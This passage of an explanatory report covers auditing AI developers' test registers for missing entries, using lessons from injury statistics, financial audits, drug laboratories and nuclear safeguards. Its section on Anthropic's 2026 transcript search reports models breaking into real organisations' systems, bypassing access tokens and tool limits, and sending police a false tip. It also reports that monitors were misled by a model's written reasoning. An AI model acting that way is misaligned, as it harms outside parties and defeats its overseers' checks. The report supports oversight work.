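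- **The inspector matches the lists correctly.** A tester may remember "the virology test in mid-October", which could be any of five runs. If the inspector misses two of the 94 true matches, the estimate rises to 1,022, and the number missing from 60 to 82.
- **The entries are real.** If 20 of the 940 entries were fictitious, staff could not name them, and the estimate would be about 2% too high. The inspector should therefore vouch for the entries before she uses the formula.

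She could pick several dates at random and ask each person, separately and in confidence, for every test they ran on those days. If she lets staff name whatever comes to mind, they will choose the memorable tests. Asking by date should bring in more of the routine ones that people forget, though it won't make anyone reveal a secret. A third list, from a source independent of the register and the staff, would help her check whether the first two are related.

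### Workplace injuries

Researchers have used capture-recapture to check US records of workplace injuries, which resemble a register of safety tests. Many employers must keep a log of serious injuries but have reasons to leave some out, such as avoiding higher insurance costs or the loss of a contract. Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers for figures from their logs and uses them to estimate national injury rates.

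Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the Michigan companies and workers reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from 1999 to 2001 with four other databases, including claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work. The BLS system missed 61% of the cases they found. The share missed rose to as much as 68% when they used capture-recapture analysis to estimate how many more cases appeared in none of the databases.

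For every 100 known cases, BLS had 39. If those 39 were 32% of the true total, the total was about 122, so about 22 cases were in no database. Matching the databases had already revealed most of the cases BLS missed, and that result does not depend on the assumptions of capture-recapture.

BLS missed a slightly larger share of illnesses than of injuries: 66% versus 60% of known cases, or 69% versus 67% with estimated cases included. A cut or a broken arm has an obvious time and place, while an employer can dispute whether years of work caused a lung disease.

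In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008), Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff linked Bureau of Labor Statistics survey records with workers' compensation claims in Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin for 1998 to 2001. They estimated that the survey had missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work, and the compensation systems about 69,000. Had they treated the compensation claims as complete, they would have underestimated how many injuries the survey missed.

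Boden and Ozonoff also repeated the calculation with different degrees of dependence between the two sources. An employer that files an insurance claim already has the paperwork, so it is probably more likely to log the injury as well. An injury missing from one source is then more likely to be missing from the other, and the simple formula gives too low a total. The same happens when staff mostly recall registered tests. An inspector of AI tests could also try several degrees of dependence and report a range, since she will seldom know the true value of b/a.

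BLS did not accept the highest estimates. John Ruser, then an official there, reviewed the research in *Examining Evidence on Whether BLS Undercounts Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008). He pointed out that the survey and the compensation systems don't cover exactly the same cases, and that researchers can fail to match two records of one injury. Both problems can make the gap look larger than it is, so they are serious objections to a precise figure such as 68%, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. BLS later funded more studies that matched its records with other sources.

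*Workplace Safety and Health* (GAO, 2009) examined how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) audited employers' injury logs. OSHA did not always require inspectors to interview workers, who were the only source of information in these audits independent of the employer. GAO also surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third had been pressured to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log. An inspector who compared such a log with the medical records would find no discrepancy, because the pressure had changed the treatment itself.

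GAO recommended that OSHA require the interviews. From 2009 to 2012, OSHA ran an inspection programme aimed at workplaces that reported few injuries despite being in dangerous industries. An AI regulator could similarly look for developers that report hardly any failed tests when their competitors find many in similar models. A low number would justify an inspection but not prove an omission, because the developer might have safer models or easier tests.

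OSHA has since tried to make logs more complete by protecting the people who report injuries. A 2016 rule requires employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries and bars them from retaliating against workers who use it. A 2023 rule requires many larger workplaces in dangerous industries to send OSHA details of each case every year, and OSHA publishes much of this information without the workers' names.

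If an employer publishes its injury log, an injured worker can check whether her own case is in it, though a stranger couldn't tell from the log that a case was missing. AI developers could use the same check without publishing anything, by letting every tester search the internal register and report any of her runs that have no entry.

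## Finding omissions by tracing from other records

A tester can search the register for her own runs, but an inspector who took no part in the tests has to start from a record that somebody else made. She then traces each test in that record to the register. The procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain an outside record, meaning one that the people who keep the register did not write.
2. Confirm that the outside record is itself complete.
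3. Match it to the register, run by run.
4. Get an explanation for each mismatch, and evidence for the explanation.
5. If an explanation fails, widen the search to more dates, more teams and other kinds of record.

Professional auditors often neglect the second step. Of the deficiencies that the US audit regulator identified in its 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17% involved too little testing of whether company reports and other data were accurate and complete.

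### How accountants search for unrecorded debts

*Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a McGraw Hill textbook chapter, lists ways for auditors to look for bills that a company has left out of its accounts. They can go through large purchases and payments from the weeks after the year end, much as ACCA suggests, and look at orders, delivery reports and invoices that nobody has matched to one another. They can also ask suppliers what the company owes them, including suppliers to whom it apparently owes nothing.

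These checks apply directly to AI tests. A contractor's invoice from December may be for testing in October, so the inspector should collect invoices for several months after the release. An order for ten days of a virologist's time should match at least one test entry in the register. The inspector should also contact outside evaluators for whom the register lists no tests, since an evaluator whose only test is missing looks the same in the register as one that never worked for the developer.

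The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence is a guide to how much weight to give each source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. Asking staff is not enough by itself. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so if ten testers all consult one spreadsheet before answering, their answers are little better as evidence than the spreadsheet alone.

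The inspector should therefore search the job log herself, or watch an engineer do it, instead of accepting a file that the developer has prepared. An evaluator's list that reaches her through the developer needs an extra check. The standard tells auditors to find out how a company received and handled such electronic information, and to test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. It is simpler to ask the evaluator for the list directly.

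### What each outside record misses

| Outside record | Omissions it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | Automated tests on the developer's own cluster | Tests on laptops or rented computers, and tests by hand in a chat window |
| Stored model versions | Versions that nobody tested, or whose tests have no entries | Versions that staff deleted |
| Model-access log | Any test that sent questions to the model's server, including tests by hand | The purpose of the questions, and tests on a copy of the model elsewhere |
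| Invoices | Work by contractors and paid evaluators; rented computing | Tests by the developer's own staff |
| Outside evaluators' own lists | Tests that the evaluators ran, with dates and results | All the developer's internal tests |
| Release dates | Releases without the required tests or sign-offs | Optional tests, and models that only staff use |
| Messages | Tests that people planned, discussed or abandoned | Spoken conversations and deleted messages |
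| Interviews | Tests with no electronic trace | Whatever people forget or prefer to hide |

The job log is the best place to start for automated tests. For tests done by hand, the inspector needs the model-access log, where the server that runs the model records each request. This log will contain far more ordinary work than testing, so she can narrow it to the accounts of people whose job is to test models, and ask them about any long session that has no entry in the register.

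Someone checking the register can use stored model versions and release dates to work out where they should expect tests, even though those records don't contain the tests themselves. If the developer saved 14 snapshots of a model and the register has entries for 11, the checker should ask about the other three.

Outside evaluators' lists are valuable because the developer can't edit them. In September 2026, Anthropic noted that its account of four incidents left out another one, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. But a developer or a government can prevent such a list by withholding the model before release, which leaves an inspector with one fewer list to compare with the register. The institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.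 Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this when ITPro published its article. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra and, in November, the model behind Mythos 5.2.

### Checking the outside record

An outside record can have the same kind of gap as the register. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models under a setting meant only for internal use. The setting stopped the filters from blocking dangerous exchanges and from logging what they flagged. An inspector who relied on that log would have seen no flagged exchanges and might have concluded there were none. Someone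 had to go back to the raw transcripts to find them.

Auditors can test a job log by comparing it with the computing time available. A cluster of 1,000 processors provides 720,000 processor-hours in 30 days. If the logged jobs, idle time and maintenance add up to only 690,000, then 30,000 processor-hours are unaccounted for. This check works for large gaps but not for single tests. The virology run in the invented example lasted 108 minutes, so on eight processors it would have used about 14 processor-hours, which nobody would notice was missing.

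For small tests, the inspector can start a few harmless jobs herself, from ordinary testers' accounts and at times she chooses, and check whether they all appear in the log. She should also ask who can delete log entries, how long the company keeps them, and whether it has other clusters.

The register can also reveal gaps in the outside record. If an entry describes a test that is missing from the job log, the entry may be false, or the test may have run somewhere the log does not cover. Ten such entries from the same team would suggest that the team tests on rented computers, so the inspector would also need the rental invoices.

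### From 1,300 jobs to 60 omissions

In the example, the developer's job log lists 1,300 evaluation jobs before the release. Staff classify 300 of them as either jobs that crashed before the model received a question or debugging jobs that used a dummy program in place of the model. Neither kind needs an entry. Counting each remaining job as one test run for simplicity, the inspector matches 1,000 runs to the register by run number, model fingerprint and start time. She finds entries for 940. In practice, a single job may run several tests, and a tester may need two jobs to finish one test, so the inspector has to settle how to count them before she works out how many entries are missing.

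The figure of 60 is right only if the 300 jobs were classified correctly. If somebody had labelled the five failed runs as crashes, the inspector would have counted 305 excluded jobs, 995 test runs and 55 omissions, none of them a failure. The register would have seemed 94.5% complete instead of 94%, and she could not have told from that percentage that anything was wrong.

She can check the labels against the model-access log. A job that crashed before the model received a question, or that used a dummy program, leaves no requests there, while a failed 200-question test leaves about 200. In the example, all 300 labels match the log. If 12 of the jobs had sent questions to the real model, there would have been 1,012 test runs and 72 omissions.

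It makes sense to check all 300, because a program can do it in minutes. The PCAOB's standard gives automation as one reason for examining every item instead of a sample. If the labels need human judgement, for instance because the access log is missing, she may have to check only a sample, and the result will depend on its size.

The 1,000 runs already include those that crashed halfway through, but their partial scores are worth checking. Hardware faults should interrupt high-scoring and low-scoring runs about equally often, so if the interrupted runs scored much worse than the finished ones, testers may have been stopping runs whose scores they didn't like.

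### Explaining the 60

The inspector now asks the developer about each missing run. An explanation is useful if it predicts something she can check.

| Missing runs | Developer's explanation | What she checks |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | The software that creates entries was down for two days | The software's error log, and whether the register has any automatic entries from those two days |
| 17 | Testers thought that routine repeats needed no entry | Instructions or messages from before the tests, and whether those testers left out all their repeats |
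| 5 | None; all five runs failed | Who started the runs, who saw the results, and what they wrote to each other |

If the register has a dozen automatic entries from the two days when the software was supposedly down, the first explanation fails, at least in part. The second fails if the same testers recorded the repeats that passed and left out only those with awkward results.

The PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever is necessary to resolve a disagreement between two sources, and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Here, the inspector has to ask whether the safety committee's approval should stand, since the committee never saw the five failures.

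She then widens the search from the five failures to everything the same accounts ran in the preceding months, the same tests on the developer's other models, and messages from the days when the results came in. These searches may well turn up more omissions, but she can't use them to estimate a rate for the whole register. The standard warns against projecting results from hand-picked items onto the rest, and an inspector who looks where she expects omissions will find them at a higher rate than in the rest of the register.

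### Master schedules in safety laboratories

Laboratories that test chemicals and drugs on animals have had to keep a list of studies for more than 40 years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced rules on good laboratory practice in the late 1970s, after inspectors found fabricated and badly documented studies. A laboratory's quality assurance unit must keep a master schedule of all the studies the rules cover. For each study, the schedule lists the substance, the animals or other test system, the type of study, the start date, the current status, the sponsor and the study director.

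The quality assurance unit must be independent of the staff who direct and carry out the study, so a scientist whose study is going badly does not control the schedule. The schedule also records each study's status, so a study stopped after three months stays on it, and an inspector can ask why it ended.

An inspector who picks studies from the master schedule and compares them with the raw data is vouching. To find a study that is missing from the schedule, she can start from the storeroom's records, since the rules require the laboratory to document the receipt and distribution of each batch of a test substance. If some of a batch went to a study that is not on the schedule, the schedule is incomplete. She can also trace from animal purchases, stored tissue samples and invoices to sponsors.

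The rules exclude basic exploratory studies that only test whether a substance has any potential use. A laboratory could misuse this exemption by calling a study exploratory after a bad result, just as an AI developer could misuse the debugging label.

### Audit trails in drug factories

Drug factories test each batch before they sell it, often with instruments that separate a sample into its chemical components. The instrument's software saves a file for each measurement, and many systems also keep an audit trail of who created, changed or deleted each file and when. US regulations require laboratory records to include complete data from all tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications, so FDA inspectors compare the files and audit trails on the instruments with the results in the laboratory's official records.

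After such an inspection in November 2013, FDA sent a warning letter in May 2014 to Sun Pharmaceutical Industries, an Indian drug maker, about its factory at Karkhadi in Gujarat. FDA wrote that the factory frequently ran "unofficial" tests on samples, disregarded the results and reported those of later tests. During stability testing, which checks whether a drug stays within its limits over its shelf life, staff had tested a sample from one batch six times and then deleted the data. FDA had already stopped imports from the factory in March 2014.

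Vouching may not expose such deletions, because the test in the official record can be genuine. Only someone who started from the instrument's computer would learn of the six deleted tests. The deletions don't prove that the six results were bad, but they prevent anyone from checking.

Laboratories may legitimately run trial measurements to check that an instrument is working. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, FDA objects to using real samples in trial runs as a way of testing until a batch passes. If a laboratory needs a real sample to check the instrument, the sample should come from a different batch from the one under test. An AI developer could adopt this rule by debugging with a dummy program or an old model, never the version up for release. Any job that sent questions to that version would then count as a test run, whatever staff called the job.

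If analysts share a password, the inspector can't tell from the audit trail which of them deleted a file, and if they have administrator rights, they may be able to switch the trail off. FDA has criticised laboratories for both practices. The inspector should therefore look for periods when the trail recorded nothing and compare them with the instrument's usage log.

### The barred files at Le Creusot

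Sometimes the record to trace from is a second set of files inside the same company. The forge at Le Creusot in eastern France makes large steel parts for nuclear reactors, and its customers receive a manufacturing file for each part. In spring 2016 the forge's owner, Areva, told the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, that it had found irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965. About 50 of them appeared to be in use in French nuclear power stations. The irregularities included inconsistencies, changes and omissions in manufacturing details and test results.

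Staff had marked certain files with bars and kept them apart. These "barred files" held information about problems that the customers' versions left out. A customer could have checked every page of its own file without noticing the omission, because the file was internally consistent. The omission became visible only when someone compared the two versions.

After tests revealed a flaw in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville, ASN asked for a review of the forge. It considered the first review too narrow, and Areva found the barred files only after ASN told it to go further back. Later checks also found irregularities in files without bars, so the bars did not mark every affected file. In 2017, ASN required the power company EDF to review the files for every part from the forge in its reactors.

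Some of the irregularities had serious consequences. A part in a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor did not match the description that ASN had approved, and the reactor stayed shut from June 2016 to April 2018.

At an AI developer, the equivalent of the barred files might be a private folder of early results or a chat channel that only one team can read. An inspector should ask each team where it keeps results before they go into the register. She should also compare internal drafts of test reports with the versions that reached the safety committee, and ask about any test that appears in a draft but not in the final report, even if the register has an entry for it.

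### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic searched its stored logs on a much larger scale. It went through transcripts of its tests, which record what a model wrote and did, to find harmful actions that nobody had noticed at the time. It had to decide where to look, as anyone searching for missing register entries must, although it was not looking for those.

| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
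|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | Three incidents in which models got into real organisations' systems |
| August | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and nothing of similar or worse severity |
| By 9 October | More transcripts from evaluations and internal use | Less severe actions, some involving government websites |

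Anthropic began its first search after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, and at first dated the earliest incidents to April. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, because it had to compile the list of transcripts again for METR.

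Its next search first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

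Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the October findings. Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms, bypassed a token or a fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

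The search that Anthropic described on 9 September may have missed this transcript, or it may have found it and ranked the tip as less severe than the four incidents. Either way, a reader would have been wrong to take "no other cases of similar or worse severity" to mean no other cases. An inspector who reports on omissions should therefore state what she counted as serious and how many less serious omissions she found.

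The affected organisations could not have done this work for Anthropic. The police marked the tip as spam, and its optional name and contact fields were blank. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the July incidents did not know anyone had accessed their systems until Anthropic told them. On the day of the October report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Those notices could give inspectors another outside list, but only of incidents a company has noticed.

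An AI that reads the logs can also be misled by the explanations in them. Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the first three incidents, and they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. An inspector's AI could make the same mistake when classifying the 300 excluded jobs if a transcript contains a plausible remark about debugging. The inspector should have it judge the actions separately from the explanations, and use an ordinary program for simple questions, such as how many requests reached the model.

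Outsiders can't easily check the October review. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave fewer details for the same reason. It also reported only the cases it had identified "to date" and plans to disclose more as it scans further transcripts.

### What access an inspector needs

An inspector can trace only from the records the developer lets her see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to the models, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records, and staff for interviews. Of these, the computing records are the most useful for finding missing test runs, and the governance records are the most useful for finding missing sign-offs.

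In the proposal, Brundage and colleagues grade audits in four levels. They call the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, the peak of current practice. They want the leading developers to move soon to the second, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor with a good job log may be able to find forgotten tests today, but she can't promise that a determined developer has hidden nothing.

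Gomez and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on internal audit, sort the information into four types. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of controls. Operational information covers interviews, incident records and the outputs of internal tests, and technical information covers logs, code and monitoring systems. Tracing depends mostly on operational and technical information, because a developer could hand over all its policies and reports without giving the inspector any record to match to the register.

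Developers have good reasons to be careful with this material. A job log can show competitors what a company is researching and how much computing power it uses on each project. Messages contain private remarks about colleagues. The raw output of a biology test may itself be dangerous, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

As safeguards, Brundage and colleagues propose that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive records, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Gomez and colleagues describe different levels of access for different auditors, sealed rooms for reading documents, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can retrieve data. Such limits can hinder tracing. If an auditor can retrieve only 50 log lines a day, she will need 26 working days to see all 1,300 jobs.

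Matching requires very little sensitive information. The developer could give the inspector a version of the job log with only the run number, start and end times, account, model fingerprint and exit status, and replace project names with codes. She would need to see the questions and answers only for mismatches and for the excluded jobs she doubts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This may work for a long policy document, but it suits a job log poorly because a summary can leave out the line she is looking for.

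The contract should let the inspector look beyond the dates that the developer considers relevant. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can extend, whereas METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI.

Choosing who does the tracing involves another compromise. Gomez and colleagues note that a company's own auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders, but people may doubt their independence, even if they report to the board. Internal auditors could match the complete job log every month, and outsiders could repeat the match from the original records for a few randomly chosen weeks. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want a body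 that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit before the results come out. An inspector checking a register should copy the register and the job log before she shows the developer her list of mismatches. Otherwise, staff could add the missing entries and then report that she had made a mistake.

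## How many records to sample, and what a clean sample shows

A program can match every run in a job log to the register, but an inspector needs a sample when each match takes human judgement or when the developer limits how much of the log she can retrieve. She then has to decide how many runs to check and what she can conclude if all of them have entries.

The sample has to come from an outside record, such as the job log, because a sample from the register, however large, can't reveal what the register omits.

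### The chance of catching an omission

Suppose the outside record lists N test runs, D of them have no entry in the register, and the inspector picks n runs at random. She could draw C(N, n) different samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Of these samples, C(N − D, n) contain no omission. The chance that hers contains at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

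If she draws from the register itself, D is zero, the fraction equals 1, and her chance is zero for any n.

In the example, N is 1,000 and D is 60. Suppose she checks 50 runs. The chance that the first one has an entry is 940/1,000. If it does, the chance for the second is 939/999, and so on down to 891/951 for the fiftieth. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives about 4%, so she has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 60 omissions. Her chance of finding any of the five failed runs is 23%.

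| Runs checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding any of the 60 omissions | Chance of finding any of the 5 failures | Chance of finding one particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 41% | 10% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 67% | 20% |
| 450 | Over 99% | 95% | 45% |
| 950 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

A small sample is therefore good at showing that a register is incomplete but often misses the omissions that matter. With 50 checks, the inspector has about a 73% chance of finding at least one routine omission but none of the failures. If she stopped there, she might report that the developer was careless about recording repeats, and she would not know about the five omitted failures.

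A 23% chance of detection may still be enough to deter a developer, since in the earlier example a $100 million fine made an omission unprofitable at any chance above 20%. So a regulator that wants to discourage omissions needs far fewer checks than one that has to vouch for a particular release.

### What no omissions in 50 shows

Suppose all 50 sampled runs have entries in the register. If 57 of the 1,000 runs were missing from it, a sample of 50 would include none of them 4.9% of the time. If 56 were missing, this would happen 5.2% of the time. At 95% confidence, the inspector can therefore rule out 57 or more omissions, a rate of 5.7% or higher, but she can't rule out 56.

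The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this register is missing fewer than 57 runs. That chance also depends on what she knew beforehand. If a former employee had told her that the developer hides bad results, a clean sample of 50 should not reassure her much.

For a quick estimate of the limit, she can divide 3 by the number of runs checked. A clean sample of 50 gives 6%, and one of 150 gives 2%. Even at 2%, the register could omit about 20 of 1,000 runs, including all five failures.

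Plant-health inspectors face the same limit when they check a shipment for pests. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, warns that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below a certain level. Under its guidance, inspectors set the confidence level in advance, commonly 99% for plants intended for planting and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. The difference makes sense because a pest on a living plant is more likely to spread. Someone inspecting an AI test register could likewise require more confidence for biology tests than for routine repeats.

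### The FDA's sampling tables

For years, US inspectors of medical device factories could look up these limits in tables in FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999). FDA's *Sampling Plans* explains how to use the tables. An inspector might use them to check device history records, which document how a manufacturer made its products.

| Upper limit on the share of bad records | No bad records in (95% confidence) | One bad record in (95%) | Two bad records in (95%) | No bad records in (99%) |
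|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | 17 | 22 | 15 |
| 20% | 17 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| 10% | 35 | 52 | 72 | 51 |
| 5% | 72 | 115 | 157 | 107 |

Under the FDA's tables, an inspector who reads 35 records and finds nothing wrong can put the share of bad records at no more than 10%. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the tables require 72 clean records, while the calculation above requires only 59. The higher figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

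The instructions are sensible for AI registers too. The inspector chooses the table by risk, such as the 99% table for a life-supporting device. She picks records at random if she can, and may read all of them if there are only about 30. If she finds problems, she reports the total number of records and the table, row and sample size she used, so a reader can work out what the result means.

FDA also warns that a violation is not "acceptable" just because the table has a column for it. Likewise, showing that its omission rate is below 5% does not entitle a developer to leave out 50 runs in 1,000.

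To test for omissions using the tables, an AI inspector would sample runs from the job log and count each run missing from the register as a bad record.

On 2 February 2026, the FDA stopped using the inspection method that this guide describes, according to its *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs*. Inspectors now follow FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026). In a briefing on the change, FDA said the old method matched a regulation that FDA had replaced, and called the new process risk-based. The change doesn't affect the statistics, so the old tables are still a convenient reference.

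### Omissions that the inspector fails to recognise

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every omission in her sample. In practice, she may look up run 0412, find the entry for another run of the same virology test and accept it as a match. She may also believe a real test was a debugging job because it was mislabelled.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, treats selecting a defective item and identifying it as defective as two separate steps. Its safeguards glossary defines detection probability as the chance of doing both for at least one defective item (IAEA, 2022).

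If the AI inspector recognises only half of the omissions she comes across, her chance of finding at least one of the 60 falls from 96% to about 79%, and her chance of finding at least one of the five failures falls from 23% to about 12%. Checking more runs can't fully make up for this, because if the register had a single omission, she would have only a 50% chance of noticing it even if she checked all 1,000 runs.

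To measure her own recognition rate, she can have a colleague delete 20 entries from her copy of the register without telling her which. If she notices only 12 of those gaps when she checks the corresponding runs, her rate is about 60%, and she should improve her matching before she enlarges the sample.

She should also let each register entry match only one run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with "borrowing", where one site lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. IAEA inspectors can counter this by visiting both sites at the same time or close together. For a register, a program that marks each entry as used once it is matched would be enough.

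### Choosing which runs to check

The inspector can improve her chances of finding a serious omission by checking every run in the small groups where one would matter most, and sampling the rest. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 runs tested dangerous abilities on versions close to release. She would check all 120 and sample 50 of the other 880.

| Where the five failures are | All 120 high-risk runs plus 50 others | 170 runs at random |
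|---|---|---|
| At least one among the 120 | 100% | About 61% |
| All among the other 880 | About 25% | About 61% |

The first plan is better only if she chooses the high-risk group well. She should define it by facts that the developer can't easily change, such as the model's fingerprint and the date, rather than by the team's description of the test. Runs repeated within a day are also worth including, since a bad result is one reason to repeat a test. She has to report the two groups' omission rates separately.

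The inspector should draw her random numbers only after she has copied the register and the job log, or staff could add the missing entries for the 50 runs she is about to check. Picking every twentieth run is riskier than picking at random, because anyone who knows the starting point can work out the whole sample.

The IAEA uses a similar method at factories that make nuclear fuel. The operator files its operating data in a "mailbox" almost as events happen, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date. The operator has therefore committed to its data before it knows which part the inspectors will check.

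If an inspector finds an omission in the sample, she should enlarge the sample. IAEA inspectors calculate a follow-up sample when they find one or more defects in the first. The FDA's tables also allow for this, since one bad record in 115 supports the same 5% limit as none in 72. But the inspector needs to set the rule for enlarging the sample before she starts. If she keeps adding runs until the rate looks acceptable, she makes the same mistake as a developer who reruns a test until the model passes.

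For a register of safety tests, what was omitted also matters more than the rate of omission. After finding one unexplained gap, the reviewer in the example would do better to check all 1,000 runs, if she has the time and access, because that first gap has only a 1 in 12 chance of being one of the five failures. The FDA instructions let an inspector stop early once she has found more bad records than the chosen column allows, but warn that she may then overlook other kinds of problem.

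### The EU code's five samples

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This sample is much smaller, and it comes from the tests themselves rather than from the register. According to the code, the samples should make it easier to interpret the results independently.

Checking five samples would probably expose a fault that affected much of the test. If half of the answers were empty, for example, the chance that at least one of the five was empty would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

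Five sample answers are of little use for detecting anything rare. If 1% of the model's answers contained dangerous instructions, a sample of five would include one only about 5% of the time. If all five answers are harmless, the AI Office can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about 45%. Five answers also could not show whether a score such as run 0412's 65.5% was really above the 60% limit.

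The AI Office would have to ask for about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer if 1% of answers were dangerous. The developer supplies the samples, so it could draw several sets and send the most flattering one. The office could prevent this by choosing the question numbers itself, once the developer can no longer change the results.

The office can sample only from tests that the developer has listed, however many samples it requests. A developer that left the five failed runs out of its report could send five or even five hundred genuine samples from every other test without revealing the omission.

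### How nuclear inspectors set the size of a sample

Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check a sample of the declared containers. IAEA gives this formula for the sample size:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the number that someone would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance that the sample misses all D. Each container has a probability of 1 − n/N of being left out of a sample of n, so the probability that all D are left out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this approximation equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

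For the five failures among 1,000 test runs, with β at 5%, the approximate formula gives a sample of 451 runs after rounding up, and the exact answer is 450. Krieger and Burr of the IAEA, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method needs either the same number of samples or up to three fewer in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards. They note that the saving is attractive when samples are expensive.

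The IAEA calculates D from the amount of material that would be dangerous. It treats about 8 kg of plutonium, for instance, as enough that nobody can rule out a bomb. If each container holds 1 kg, a thief has to empty at least eight to get that much, so D is 8.

A technical manual, IAEA (1982), applies the formula to a fuel factory with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. Someone would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so the inspectors need to check only 470 items, or about 4%. If the loss they wanted to detect could come from a single item, they would have to check 11,400.

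Sampling works less well for safety tests mainly because a developer may need to leave out only one failed test to change a release decision, while a thief at this factory has to tamper with many items. An inspector who copies the IAEA's method should first ask how few omissions could do serious harm. If the answer is one, she should try to check every run instead of a sample.

The manual also covers a thief who spreads the theft over different kinds of material, hoping that no single sample will reveal it. In one example, the thief takes 600 kg from each of the two largest groups and the rest from three others. The inspectors then have about a 30% chance of missing the theft in each large group, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five groups. The manual reports that a game-theory calculation, in which thief and inspector each choose their best strategy, gives almost the same sample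 sizes. Similarly, if an AI inspector checks 45% of each team's runs, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of five missing failures, however the developer distributes them among the teams.

The IAEA lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities, so nuclear inspectors don't always aim for 95%. For the five failures, these would require about 44, 130 and 370 checks. Even with a 20% chance of detection per release, a developer that left out five failed runs at each of five releases would have about a 67% chance of getting caught at least once.

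### Why the IAEA also looks for undeclared material

In the IAEA's formula, N includes only the containers a country has declared, so inspectors could measure every one and learn nothing about a secret plant elsewhere.

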